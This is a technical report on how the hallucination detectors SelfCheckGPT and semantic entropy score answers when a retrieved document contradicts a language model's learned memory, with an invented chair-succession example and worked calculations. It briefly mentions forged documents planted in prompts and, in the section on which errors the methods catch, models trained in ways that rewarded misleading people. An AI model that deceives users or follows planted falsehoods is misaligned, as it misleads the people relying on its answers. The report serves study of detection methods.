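# SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy when the supplied evidence contradicts a language model's memory

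## Supplied evidence against what the model has learned

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give fluent but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Checking every answer against an outside source is slow, so researchers have also built detectors that use the model's own output to give each answer a score, which is higher when the answer looks more doubtful. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy are two such detectors. Both put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers, assuming that well-learned facts come out the same each time and guesses vary.

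Many systems now retrieve passages from a search engine or company database and add them to the question before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The passages supply facts that were missing from the training data, and sometimes facts that contradict it. Repeated answers then reflect both the passages and the training data, so it is no longer obvious what agreement or disagreement among them indicates.

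Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric knowledge as what a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Here, parametric memory means the knowledge a model has learned this way and can use to answer a question without any document in the prompt. Asking the question without a document reveals this memory. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, write r(q) for the model's answer to a question q alone, and r(q|c) for its answer to q with a context c. In this report, r(q) is the memory answer, and the context answer is the one the document supports.

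A single reply to a bare question is weak evidence that a model has learned something. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) therefore count a fact as part of a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer under every rewording of the question and also rejects the alternatives. They treat the facts that pass this test as a lower bound on what the model believes, because models tend to agree with whatever a user asserts.

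### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Context-memory conflict arises when the context supports one answer and the model's parametric memory supports another. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from two other conflicts that can look the same in a model's outputs, since all three can make its answers vary.

Inter-context conflict is a disagreement among the supplied documents. For example, two news reports in the same prompt might give different casualty figures for an event the model may have learned nothing about. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) contributes a dataset of 5,781 such conflicts of six types, ranging from misinformation to ambiguity. The seven models it tested resolved them poorly and consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier. A model with this bias could give the same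 answer in every sample simply because of the order of the documents.

Intra-memory conflict can occur without a supplied document. Augenstein traces it to contradictory versions of a fact in the training data, and Xu and colleagues describe how it makes a model answer differently when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a dataset from Augenstein's group, includes facts that change over time and facts that depend on viewpoint. Its experiments found more intra-memory conflict for these than for facts with a single truth value. Semantic entropy was one of the measures in those experiments. It can therefore be used both to detect hallucinations and to gauge how much the training data disagreed, so a high score has more than one possible interpretation.

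*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that experimenters have more control over context-memory conflict than over contradictions inside the training data, because additional context can change the former but not the latter. They can keep the model and the question fixed, swap the document, and compare the answers.

A model can face any of these conflicts and still answer correctly. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) distinguishes a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between sources, from a hallucination, which is an output that departs from the facts or from the input.

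It is less clear how often context-memory conflict occurs in practice. Augenstein reports that documents returned by real searches rarely conflict with a model's memory, and that artificial datasets exaggerate how strongly models resist the context. If conflicts are rare, a detector's weakness on them can do only limited damage to its average performance. But *Conflicts in Texts* names updated information as a prevalent cause, and recent changes are one of the main reasons for adding documents to a prompt, so conflicts probably occur when users most need the document.

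### Alder and Brook

This report uses an invented example from here on. A model finished training while Alder chaired an organisation. Alder's role appeared often in the training data, and nothing there contradicted it. Later, a user asks the model who chairs the organisation, and the prompt includes an announcement that Brook has taken over. The memory answer is Alder and the context answer is Brook.

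The example has two versions, and the announcement is worded the same in both. In the first, it is genuine and Brook is now the chair. In the second, someone forged it and Alder is still the chair.

The versions match the two main causes of context-memory conflict in the survey by Xu and colleagues. In temporal misalignment, the world has changed since training, so the context is the better source. In misinformation pollution, someone has planted a falsehood in the documents or the conversation, so the model's memory is the better source. Xu and colleagues complain that remedies for conflict have contradictory goals because they don't account for this difference. Some methods push the model to follow the context and others push it to distrust the context, and neither approach is right in general.

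With two versions and two possible answers, there are four cases.

| Announcement | Model's answer | Faithful to the context? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Brook | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine | Alder | No | No |
| Forged | Brook | Yes | No |
| Forged | Alder | No | Yes |

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the context, whether or not the context is true, and correct if it agrees with the facts. When the announcement is genuine, the faithful answer is also the correct one, so a test of either property also tests the other. When the announcement is forged, no answer can be both faithful and correct.

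Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) build their method on this distinction in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They point out that the literature uses "hallucination" in two incompatible ways. Some work, including the dialogue dataset FaithDial, applies the word to anything the retrieved documents do not support, even when it is correct. They prefer to reserve it for factual errors, so that a true statement from outside the documents does not count. A detector that flags Alder under the forged announcement is therefore correct by FaithDial's definition but mistaken by theirs, because Alder is the true answer. A detector's reported success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the experimenters used to label the answers.

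*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses a stricter sense of faithfulness, which requires that the model actually used the document it cites. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may answer Berlin from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. The output looks the same as if the answer had come from the document. Most of this ambiguity disappears when the document contradicts the model's memory. The model answers Alder without the announcement, so an answer of Brook almost certainly comes from the announcement.

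The right answer also depends on how the question is worded. If the user had asked whom the announcement names as chair, Brook would be the right answer in both versions. Sun and colleagues show that the same conflicting passage can help or harm, depending on whether the task requires the document's content or the model's own knowledge. The question in the running example is about the world, and correctness is the standard throughout.

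Real models also produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a document, it answered 20 mg; the reference answer was 30 mg. With the reference text, it answered 30 mg. When the researchers changed the dose in the text to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. In these last two cases, the model's memory and the document were both wrong, a possibility that the Alder and Brook table omits for simplicity.

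Wu and colleagues included questions where the context is right and the model's memory is wrong, as well as the reverse, because a model that always ignores the context would score well on a dataset made only of false documents. They therefore measure two error rates separately. Prior bias is the probability of a wrong response when the context is right and the memory answer is wrong, and context bias is that probability when the context is wrong and the memory answer is right.

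In testing, a detector that flagged every departure from the model's memory would do well on forged announcements and fail on every genuine one. Some studies of conflict between memory and evidence cannot reveal this failure because they leave out facts that change. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists as limitations that it assumes a stable ground truth and ignores changes over time. If the truth is stable and the model has learned it correctly, any document that contradicts the model's memory is false, so the data include no case like the genuine announcement.

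### From a score to a flag

In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) describe an uncertainty method as a function that takes a model, its input and one of its responses and returns a number. Ideally, the number is low for correct responses and high for incorrect ones. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every answer that scores above it, perhaps by withholding the answer or sending it to a human.

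It can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a correct answer that the detector flags. A missed error is a wrong answer that it lets pass. Take five answers with invented scores:

- three correct answers, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4
- two wrong answers, at 0.3 and 0.6

With the threshold at 0.25, the detector flags both wrong answers but also flags the correct answer that scored 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes this false alarm, but the detector then misses the wrong answer that scored 0.3. No threshold avoids both mistakes, because a wrong answer scored lower than a correct one.

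AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the answers, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. The five answers form six pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answer at 0.6 scores higher than all three correct ones, and the wrong answer at 0.3 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is five out of six, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

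Fadeeva and colleagues computed the AUROC of semantic entropy against factual correctness on four question-answering datasets, with five retrieved Wikipedia passages in each prompt. The values ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 for Llama 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, and from 0.56 to 0.72 for Falcon 3B Base, another small model. The questions were not chosen for conflict between the passages and what the models had learned, so these figures do not measure performance on such conflicts separately.

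AUROC also doesn't measure whether a fixed threshold still works when the evidence contradicts the model's memory. If a contradicting document raised every score in the example by 0.2, the ranking would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But a threshold of 0.25, chosen on ordinary questions, would now flag all five answers, including the three correct ones. If conflict lowered the scores instead, the ranking could again stay the same while wrong answers fell below the threshold and were missed. An experiment on conflict therefore has to report false alarms and missed errors at a stated threshold as well as the AUROC.

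Whether the uncertainty scores should fall depends on whether the announcement in the prompt is genuine. Soudani and colleagues give an example in which a model first names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium, then switches to Old Trafford when given a correct document. They require uncertainty to fall in such cases, which is sensible under their stated assumption that the context is trustworthy and factually correct. But if a forged announcement makes a model switch from Alder to Brook, a falling score would make the false answer more likely to be accepted.

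The cases in which the model answers Brook deserve most of the attention, because current models usually follow a lone contradicting document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time. The question for these cases is whether the scores pass Brook when it is right and flag it when it is wrong, since a detector has to do both well.

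## How SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy score an answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so it should give the same answer every time. At temperature 1, it picks each token with the probability it assigned.

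### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, wanted a detector for systems such as ChatGPT that returned text but no token probabilities, and they wanted it to work without a database of facts. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the prompt once at temperature 0. This is the main answer, and software splits it into sentences.
2. The model answers the same prompt N more times at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
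3. A comparison function takes one sentence of the main answer and one whole sample. It returns a number near 0 if the sample supports the sentence and near 1 if it does not.
4. The average of these numbers over the N samples is the score of the sentence, and the average over all sentences is the score of the whole answer.

The result is called the consistency score, although it rises as the samples become less consistent with the main answer. The samples have to come from exactly the same prompt, including any document in it, because changing the prompt would also affect the score.

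Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison functions. One relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A small NLI model reads the sample S_n and the sentence r_i and produces a raw score z_e for entailment and z_c for contradiction. The method turns these into a probability and averages it over the samples:

P(contradict | r_i, S_n) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

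score(r_i) = (1/N) × Σ_n P(contradict | r_i, S_n)

The formula leaves out the NLI model's third output, "neutral". If a sample never mentions the subject of the sentence, neither "entailment" nor "contradiction" fits, and the probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The other four variants change only the comparison:

- The BERTScore variant finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to r_i, averages the similarities and subtracts the result from 1. Two sentences that differ only in a name can still look similar by this measure.
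- The question-answering variant writes multiple-choice questions about r_i and answers them once from the main answer and once from each sample. The score rises with the share of answers that do not match.
- The n-gram variant fits a simple word-frequency model to the samples and the main answer, then checks how improbable the words of r_i are under it. Its scores have no upper limit of 1.
- The prompt variant asks a language model whether the sample supports r_i, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

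### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy is difficult to apply to text because a model can express one answer in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of these three strings is 0.94. Semantic entropy is calculated over meanings instead of strings, so the two Paris answers count as one. The probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

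The method first draws M answers to the prompt, then groups them into semantic clusters. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other. The entailment check includes the question, so that "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris". The method compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and opens a new cluster if none matches.

Clustering can separate answers that agree or merge answers that differ. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, report that a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 in one sample and to 1 October 1998 in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate clusters and the entropy was misleadingly high. In the accompanying blog post of the same title, OATML, the Oxford research group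 behind the method, mentions the opposite error. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

Once the clusters exist, each meaning c gets the combined probability of all the token sequences that express it, and the semantic entropy of a prompt x is

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) × ln p(c|x)

Nobody can list every sequence a model might produce, so this quantity must be estimated from the M samples. The two main papers use different estimators, which affects how to interpret published values.

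### Different estimators, different scales

Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of the sampled sequences in each cluster, take the negative logarithm of each sum, and average the results over the clusters. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the cluster probabilities to add up to 1 and weight each logarithm by the probability of its cluster. For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, they also propose a discrete version that replaces a cluster's probability with its share of the samples, so a cluster with eight of ten answers gets 0.8. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) call this version histogram semantic entropy in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*.

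Suppose that eight of ten samples share one meaning and two share another, and that the model's probabilities are also 0.8 and 0.2. The discrete version gives

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

while the average of the negative logarithms is

(0.22 + 1.61) / 2 = 0.92

The average is higher because the small cluster counts as much as the large one.

The scales also differ when all the answers agree. The discrete entropy is then always 0, but the older estimate can be higher because the sampled sequences may cover only part of the model's probability, with the rest on wordings that weren't sampled. If they cover 0.6 of it, the estimate is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. So a value of about 0.5 can mean unanimous agreement on the older scale and an eight-to-two split on the discrete one.

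OATML says it switched estimators because the new one gave much better results, although the group thinks both should have the same expected value. A threshold from a paper that used one estimator is therefore no guide for a system that uses the other. The score also depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 2, the same eight-to-two split gives 0.72. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so these problems don't affect it as long as each study uses one estimator throughout.

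### Ten samples, scored both ways

Suppose a model is asked when the organisation in the running example was founded, a fact of which it has only a vague memory. The prompt leaves out the announcement and includes no other document, so nothing in it conflicts with the model's memory. Of ten sampled answers, seven give 1962 in various wordings, two give 1964 and one gives 1958.

The three clusters have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

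−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80

The highest possible value for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30, which would require ten different answers.

For the consistency score, suppose the main answer is "The organisation was founded in 1962", and that the NLI model returns 0.02 for every sample that agrees and 0.98 for every sample that does not. The score is then (7 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.98) / 10, or 0.31. A different main answer, compared with the same ten samples, would get a different score:

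| Main answer | Samples that agree | Consistency score | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 7 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 1964 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1958 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, so the last column has the same value for every answer. Ciosek and colleagues write that semantic entropy "is always conditioned on a prompt". The consistency score measures how well the other samples support one particular answer.

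At a threshold of 0.5, a detector using semantic entropy would flag all three years. One using the consistency score would pass 1962 and flag the other two, which is helpful if the organisation dates from 1962. If the true year is 1964, the consistency score rates the correct answer much worse than the popular wrong one, whereas semantic entropy gives both the same score.

This difference doesn't show up in most experiments, because they grade only one answer per question. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, generate the graded answer at temperature 0.1 and compute the entropy from separate samples at temperature 1, so the entropy doesn't depend on the graded answer. The difference matters when some of a model's answers to the same prompt follow a document and others follow the model's memory.

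### Paragraphs and longer texts

SelfCheckGPT works sentence by sentence, so it needs no adjustment for longer texts. Semantic entropy has to be adjusted because two paragraphs about the same person almost never entail each other in full. Resampling single sentences doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that one run may continue with the person's family and another with their profession, so the answers vary even if the model's confidence in every fact is high.

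To score a paragraph with semantic entropy, a language model first breaks the text into separate factual claims. For each claim, it then writes six short questions that the claim could answer, with instructions not to give the answer away. The original model answers each question three times, and the method computes the entropy of these three answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question are refusals such as "unknown", the method sets the entropy for that question to its maximum.

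When the model answers one of these questions, its prompt contains the user's original question, the text written before the claim, and the new question, but not the claim itself. The prompt has no place for a source document because the biographies that Farquhar and colleagues tested came without any. A developer who uses the procedure in a retrieval system has to decide whether to add the retrieved passages. If the developer leaves them out, the model answers the new questions without the evidence it had when it wrote the claim, and disagreement may only reflect that missing evidence.

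The earlier text can also distort the result in the other direction. If a previous sentence already contains the fact, the model can copy it three times, and the entropy is then low because of the copying.

### The original experiments

Manakul and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 238 biographical passages in the style of Wikipedia. They gave it only each person's name and no document. Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and found 73% of them at least partly inaccurate.

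The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, recall is the share of wrong sentences that the detector flags, and the area summarises both over all thresholds. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR has a chance level that depends on the data. Here it was 0.73, the share of inaccurate sentences. The BERTScore variant scored 0.82, question answering 0.84, n-gram 0.86, NLI 0.925 and the prompt variant 0.934. The variants' scores differ enough that the name "SelfCheckGPT" alone is an incomplete description of a method.

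In another test, Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. With the NLI and prompt variants, the scores of whole passages matched human judgements more closely. But these scores depend on agreement with an outside source, so the test is no longer a consistency check. Manakul and colleagues also acknowledge that their data consist mostly of biographies by one model, and that a single sentence can mix true and false statements.

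Kuhn and colleagues supplied documents in one of their two main tests. They used Meta's OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters, and drew ten answers per question. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answered from memory, and 0.77 on CoQA, where each prompt included a paragraph containing the answer. The model answered 82.3% of CoQA questions correctly, compared with 50.6% on TriviaQA, and its answers varied less on CoQA. When it was wrong, its answers formed an average of 1.77 clusters on CoQA and 3.89 on TriviaQA. When it was right, they formed 1.27 and 1.89.

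When OPT answered a CoQA question incorrectly with a paragraph in the prompt, its sampled answers had fewer distinct meanings than even those for TriviaQA questions it answered correctly. The comparison is loose because the datasets also contain different kinds of questions, but it suggests that a document can make a model's errors more uniform and so harder for semantic entropy to detect. CoQA's paragraphs supported the reference answers, and the experiment did not separate out cases in which a paragraph contradicted what OPT had learned.

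Farquhar and colleagues, whose results are cited most often, gave the models no documents. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets, with 400 test questions from each dataset and ten samples per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which does not group answers by meaning, scored 0.691. A classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.687, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698.

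One of the five datasets, SQuAD, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers withheld the passages because, they explain, models that had them were right too often for a meaningful study of confabulation. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the 0.790 was measured on models answering from memory and may not hold for a system that puts documents in the prompt.

To test semantic entropy on longer texts, researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. Their paper calls this direct question a "self-check" baseline, but it is not SelfCheckGPT.

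### Newer results and the cost of sampling

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions, with five samples per prompt. Its results are lower than those in the original papers. The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight question-answering datasets and the AUROC on RAGTruth, a set of retrieval-augmented tasks. It also includes perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's tokens were in a single answer, so it needs no extra samples.

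| Model and task | SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, question answering | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.760 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, question answering | 0.698 | 0.660 | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 8B, question answering | 0.626 | 0.590 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 14B, question answering | 0.629 | 0.587 | 0.672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval | 0.713 | 0.513 | 0.708 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, retrieval | 0.606 | 0.603 | 0.621 |
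| Qwen3 8B, retrieval | 0.679 | 0.612 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3 14B, retrieval | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.738 |

Perplexity beats semantic entropy in every row and SelfCheckGPT in all but one. For Llama 3.1 8B on retrieval, semantic entropy is barely better than chance.

These figures probably understate how well semantic entropy works on short factual questions. In 2025, Ciosek and colleagues followed the protocol of Farquhar and colleagues closely and obtained much higher values. With five samples from Llama 3.2 3B, the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy ranged from 0.71 on SQuAD to 0.86 on SVAMP, a set of elementary maths problems. Li and colleagues report only 0.516 for the same model on maths, averaged over SVAMP and a similar dataset.

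The format of the answers may explain much of this gap. Li and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning, and two chains of reasoning can reach the same result without entailing each other. Each sample would then tend to form its own cluster, whether the result was right or wrong. If this is the cause, semantic entropy should be applied to the final answer rather than the whole response.

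SelfCheckGPT's ranking of its variants has held up better. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tested the prompt and question-answering variants on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, again without documents. The prompt variant scored higher in every comparison, though its AUC-PR ranged from 0.54 to 0.92 depending on the dataset. These are all fairly small open models, so the results may not carry over to the largest commercial ones.

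Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. The SelfCheckGPT experiments draw twenty extra answers per prompt, which takes roughly twenty times the computation of generating one. The prompt variant then needs another model call for every pair of sentence and sample, or 38,160 calls for the 1,908 sentences of the biography data. The SelfCheckGPT paper describes this variant as computationally heavy.

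Semantic entropy needs fewer samples. Kuhn and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond ten, and OATML considers about five sufficient, with the total computation, including comparisons, roughly ten times that of a single answer. Ten answers could require up to 45 comparisons, but usually need far fewer because each new answer is compared with only one member of each cluster. Performance drops with far fewer samples. In tests by Ciosek and colleagues on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, the discrete version's AUROC on Google search questions fell from 0.76 with five samples to 0.65 with two. Their own estimator, which combines the cluster counts with the model's probabilities, matched the usual performance with 59% of the samples.

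Sampling temperature also affects the scores. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsense, and clustering accuracy fell from over 92% to 61%. A low temperature can make a model look consistent by suppressing its less likely answers.

### Which errors the methods can catch

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when a model was given the same prompt asking for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D.

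Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently from what semantic entropy is meant to detect. These errors may come from false statements in the training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or training that rewarded the model for misleading people. They write that the method "does not guarantee factuality". OATML also excludes cases in which a model's training does not fit a new setting or context. Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that semantic entropy offers no protection against deception.

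SelfCheckGPT also misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, because it measures only consistency. If all ten samples had given 1962 as the founding year, the consistency score would have been 0.02 and the semantic entropy 0, whatever the true year. The experiments could not isolate this problem because they counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, as an error to detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their AUROC as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. Consistent errors still matter to a user who wants to know whether an answer is correct, and the AUROC of 0.790 already includes them at the rate they occurred in those datasets.

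None of these lists of exclusions mentions a false document in the prompt. But a model that repeats the document's false claim in every sample is also consistently wrong. Its error is not arbitrary in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because it depends on the supplied evidence rather than the random seed.

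## How a conflict changes the sampled answers and their scores

Suppose that the announcement naming Brook is in the prompt and the model answers the question ten times. If every answer is either Brook or Alder, one number describes the whole set: the following rate f, the share of answers that name Brook. Alder gets the remaining share, 1 − f, and the scores of both detectors can be worked out from f. The discrete semantic entropy is

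−(f × ln f + (1 − f) × ln(1 − f))

An ideal comparison function returns 0 when a sample agrees with the main answer and 1 when it does not. With such a function, the consistency score is 1 − f if the main answer is Brook and f if it is Alder.

| Samples (Brook / Alder) | Semantic entropy | Consistency score of Brook | Consistency score of Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
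| 6 / 4 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 / 6 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The scores are the same whether the announcement is genuine or forged, because the model receives the same prompt either way.

Semantic entropy is also the same for a 6/4 split and a 4/6 split, whereas the consistency score is worse for whichever answer is in the minority. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector passes Brook and flags Alder when the samples split 6/4, and does the reverse when they split 4/6. If the announcement is genuine, Brook is correct, so at 4/6 the detector raises a false alarm on Brook and misses the error in Alder.

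How often a user sees the minority answer depends on how the system chooses the main answer. SelfCheckGPT generates the main answer at temperature 0, which usually produces the more frequent of the two, so in a two-way split that answer's score should rarely be much above 0.5. A system that shows an answer drawn at temperature 1 will show the minority answer about 40% of the time at a 6/4 split. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector flags Brook at 6/4 even though most samples support it.

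Ten samples give only an estimate of how often the model follows the evidence. If the model names Brook with probability 0.9, all ten samples will name Brook 35% of the time, and the entropy will be 0. With five samples, this happens 59% of the time. A small tendency to answer from memory is therefore easy to miss.

### A split between two answers looks milder than guessing

With only two answers, the discrete entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Ten different guesses have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. Although seven of ten samples agreed on 1962 in the founding-year example, their entropy was 0.80, higher than that of an even split between Alder and Brook.

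This causes a problem for anyone who chooses a threshold using questions that the model answers from weak memory. A threshold of 0.75 would flag the founding year but miss every possible split between Alder and Brook. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch the 6/4 split but still miss the 9/1 split. The consistency score ranks the two examples in the opposite order, since 1962 scored 0.31 and either name in an even split scores 0.5.

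The limit of ln 2 depends on the estimator. With the older, unweighted average from Kuhn and colleagues, ln 2 is the lowest possible value for a two-way split if the samples cover all of the model's probability. A 9/1 split gives 1.20 and an even split gives 0.69, so the more lopsided split gets the higher uncertainty score.

### When a document raises entropy and when it lowers it

A document can push the entropy in either direction, depending on how the model would have answered without it. Let H₀ be the entropy of the answers without the document. Suppose that a share f of the answers switches to the context answer, that this answer did not occur before, and that the other answers keep their relative proportions. The entropy with the document is then

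h(f) + (1 − f) × H₀

where h(f) is the two-answer entropy from the first formula. The following table applies this to three kinds of memory:

| Answers without the document | Entropy without it | With it, f = 0.6 | With it, f = 0.9 | With it, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Alder | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Founding year, split 7/2/1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Ten equally likely guesses | 2.30 | 1.59 | 0.56 | 0 |

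A contradicting document raises the entropy if the model was certain of its answer beforehand and follows the document only some of the time. If the model was guessing, the document lowers the entropy at every following rate in the table. The founding year falls between these two cases, so the document raises the entropy if the model follows it less than about 73% of the time and lowers the entropy above that rate.

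The entropy is 0 in every row of the last column. If a model always answered Alder before the announcement, its entropy was 0 then too, so the entropy stayed the same even though all the answers changed.

The formula assumes that a document leaves the rest of the model's memory unchanged, which may be too simple. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which, in over 60% of cases, models disregarded an answer they otherwise knew when the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. A document might therefore change the mix of memory answers as well as their total share.

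### Checking an answer against samples drawn without the document

The SelfCheckGPT procedure keeps the document in the sampling prompt, and leaving it out gives very different results. Suppose the model names Brook nine times out of ten when the prompt includes the announcement and always names Alder when it doesn't.

| Main answer | Score against samples drawn with the announcement | Score against samples drawn without it |
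|---|---|---|
| Brook | 0.1 | 1 |
| Alder | 0.9 | 0 |

When the answers are scored against samples drawn without the announcement, Brook gets the worst possible score and Alder gets the best. The detector is then testing whether an answer departs from the model's memory, so it flags Brook every time. That flag is a false alarm if the announcement is genuine and a correct warning if someone forged it.

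Without the announcement, all ten samples name Alder and the semantic entropy is 0, so the semantic entropy detector passes whatever answer the user sees, including Brook. The same omission makes SelfCheckGPT flag every answer taken from the context.

A consistency score of 1 can result from guessing as well as from a firm memory. If the model had guessed ten different names without the announcement, and none of them was Brook, Brook would also score 1. The entropy of those ten samples would be 0 for a firm memory and 2.30 for guessing. Sampling both with and without the document can therefore distinguish a conflict from a gap in the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the document or the model's memory is right.

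A developer can create this mismatch by accident, for example by leaving the retrieved passages out of the follow-up questions for long texts. Researchers also compare the two conditions deliberately. Augenstein describes a "coherent persuasion score", which approximates how far a competing document shifts the meaning of a model's answers. It measures the strength of a conflict and is not meant to measure whether an answer is true.

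Several decoding methods, which change how a model picks its next token, also run the model with and without the document. The method in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares how surprising each token is given the document with the model's entropy without it. It treats a large gap as a sign of conflict and then gives the document more weight.

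The study defines a conflict broadly, however, as any question that a model fails to answer correctly without the document. That was 77% of the Natural Questions dataset for Llama 2 13B and 99% for OPT 6.7B, and the models must have known nothing about many of these questions. Yuan and colleagues found that token entropy fluctuated more in Llama's answers to conflicting questions than in its answers to the others. But a document should have opposite effects on guesses and firm memories, so a result that pools them is hard to apply to Alder and Brook.

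Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that this method and three similar ones are versions of a single formula. If p₀(y) is the probability of a token y without the document and p₁(y) its probability with the document, the new probability is proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 − τ) × p₁(y)^τ

At τ = 0 the model answers from memory, at τ = 1 it answers as it normally would with the document, and above 1 the document influences the answer more than it normally would.

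The formula multiplies probabilities, whereas a mixture of context and memory answers adds them, and this matters when there is a third candidate. Suppose the model gives Alder 0.89, Clay 0.10 and Brook 0.01 without the announcement, and the announcement swaps the figures for Alder and Brook. An equal mixture gives Alder and Brook 0.45 each and Clay 0.10. With τ = 0.5, the formula gives Clay 0.35 and the other two 0.33 each. Clay gets the highest probability because it has some support in both conditions. Multiplying the probabilities can therefore produce an answer that is not the most likely one either with the document or without it.

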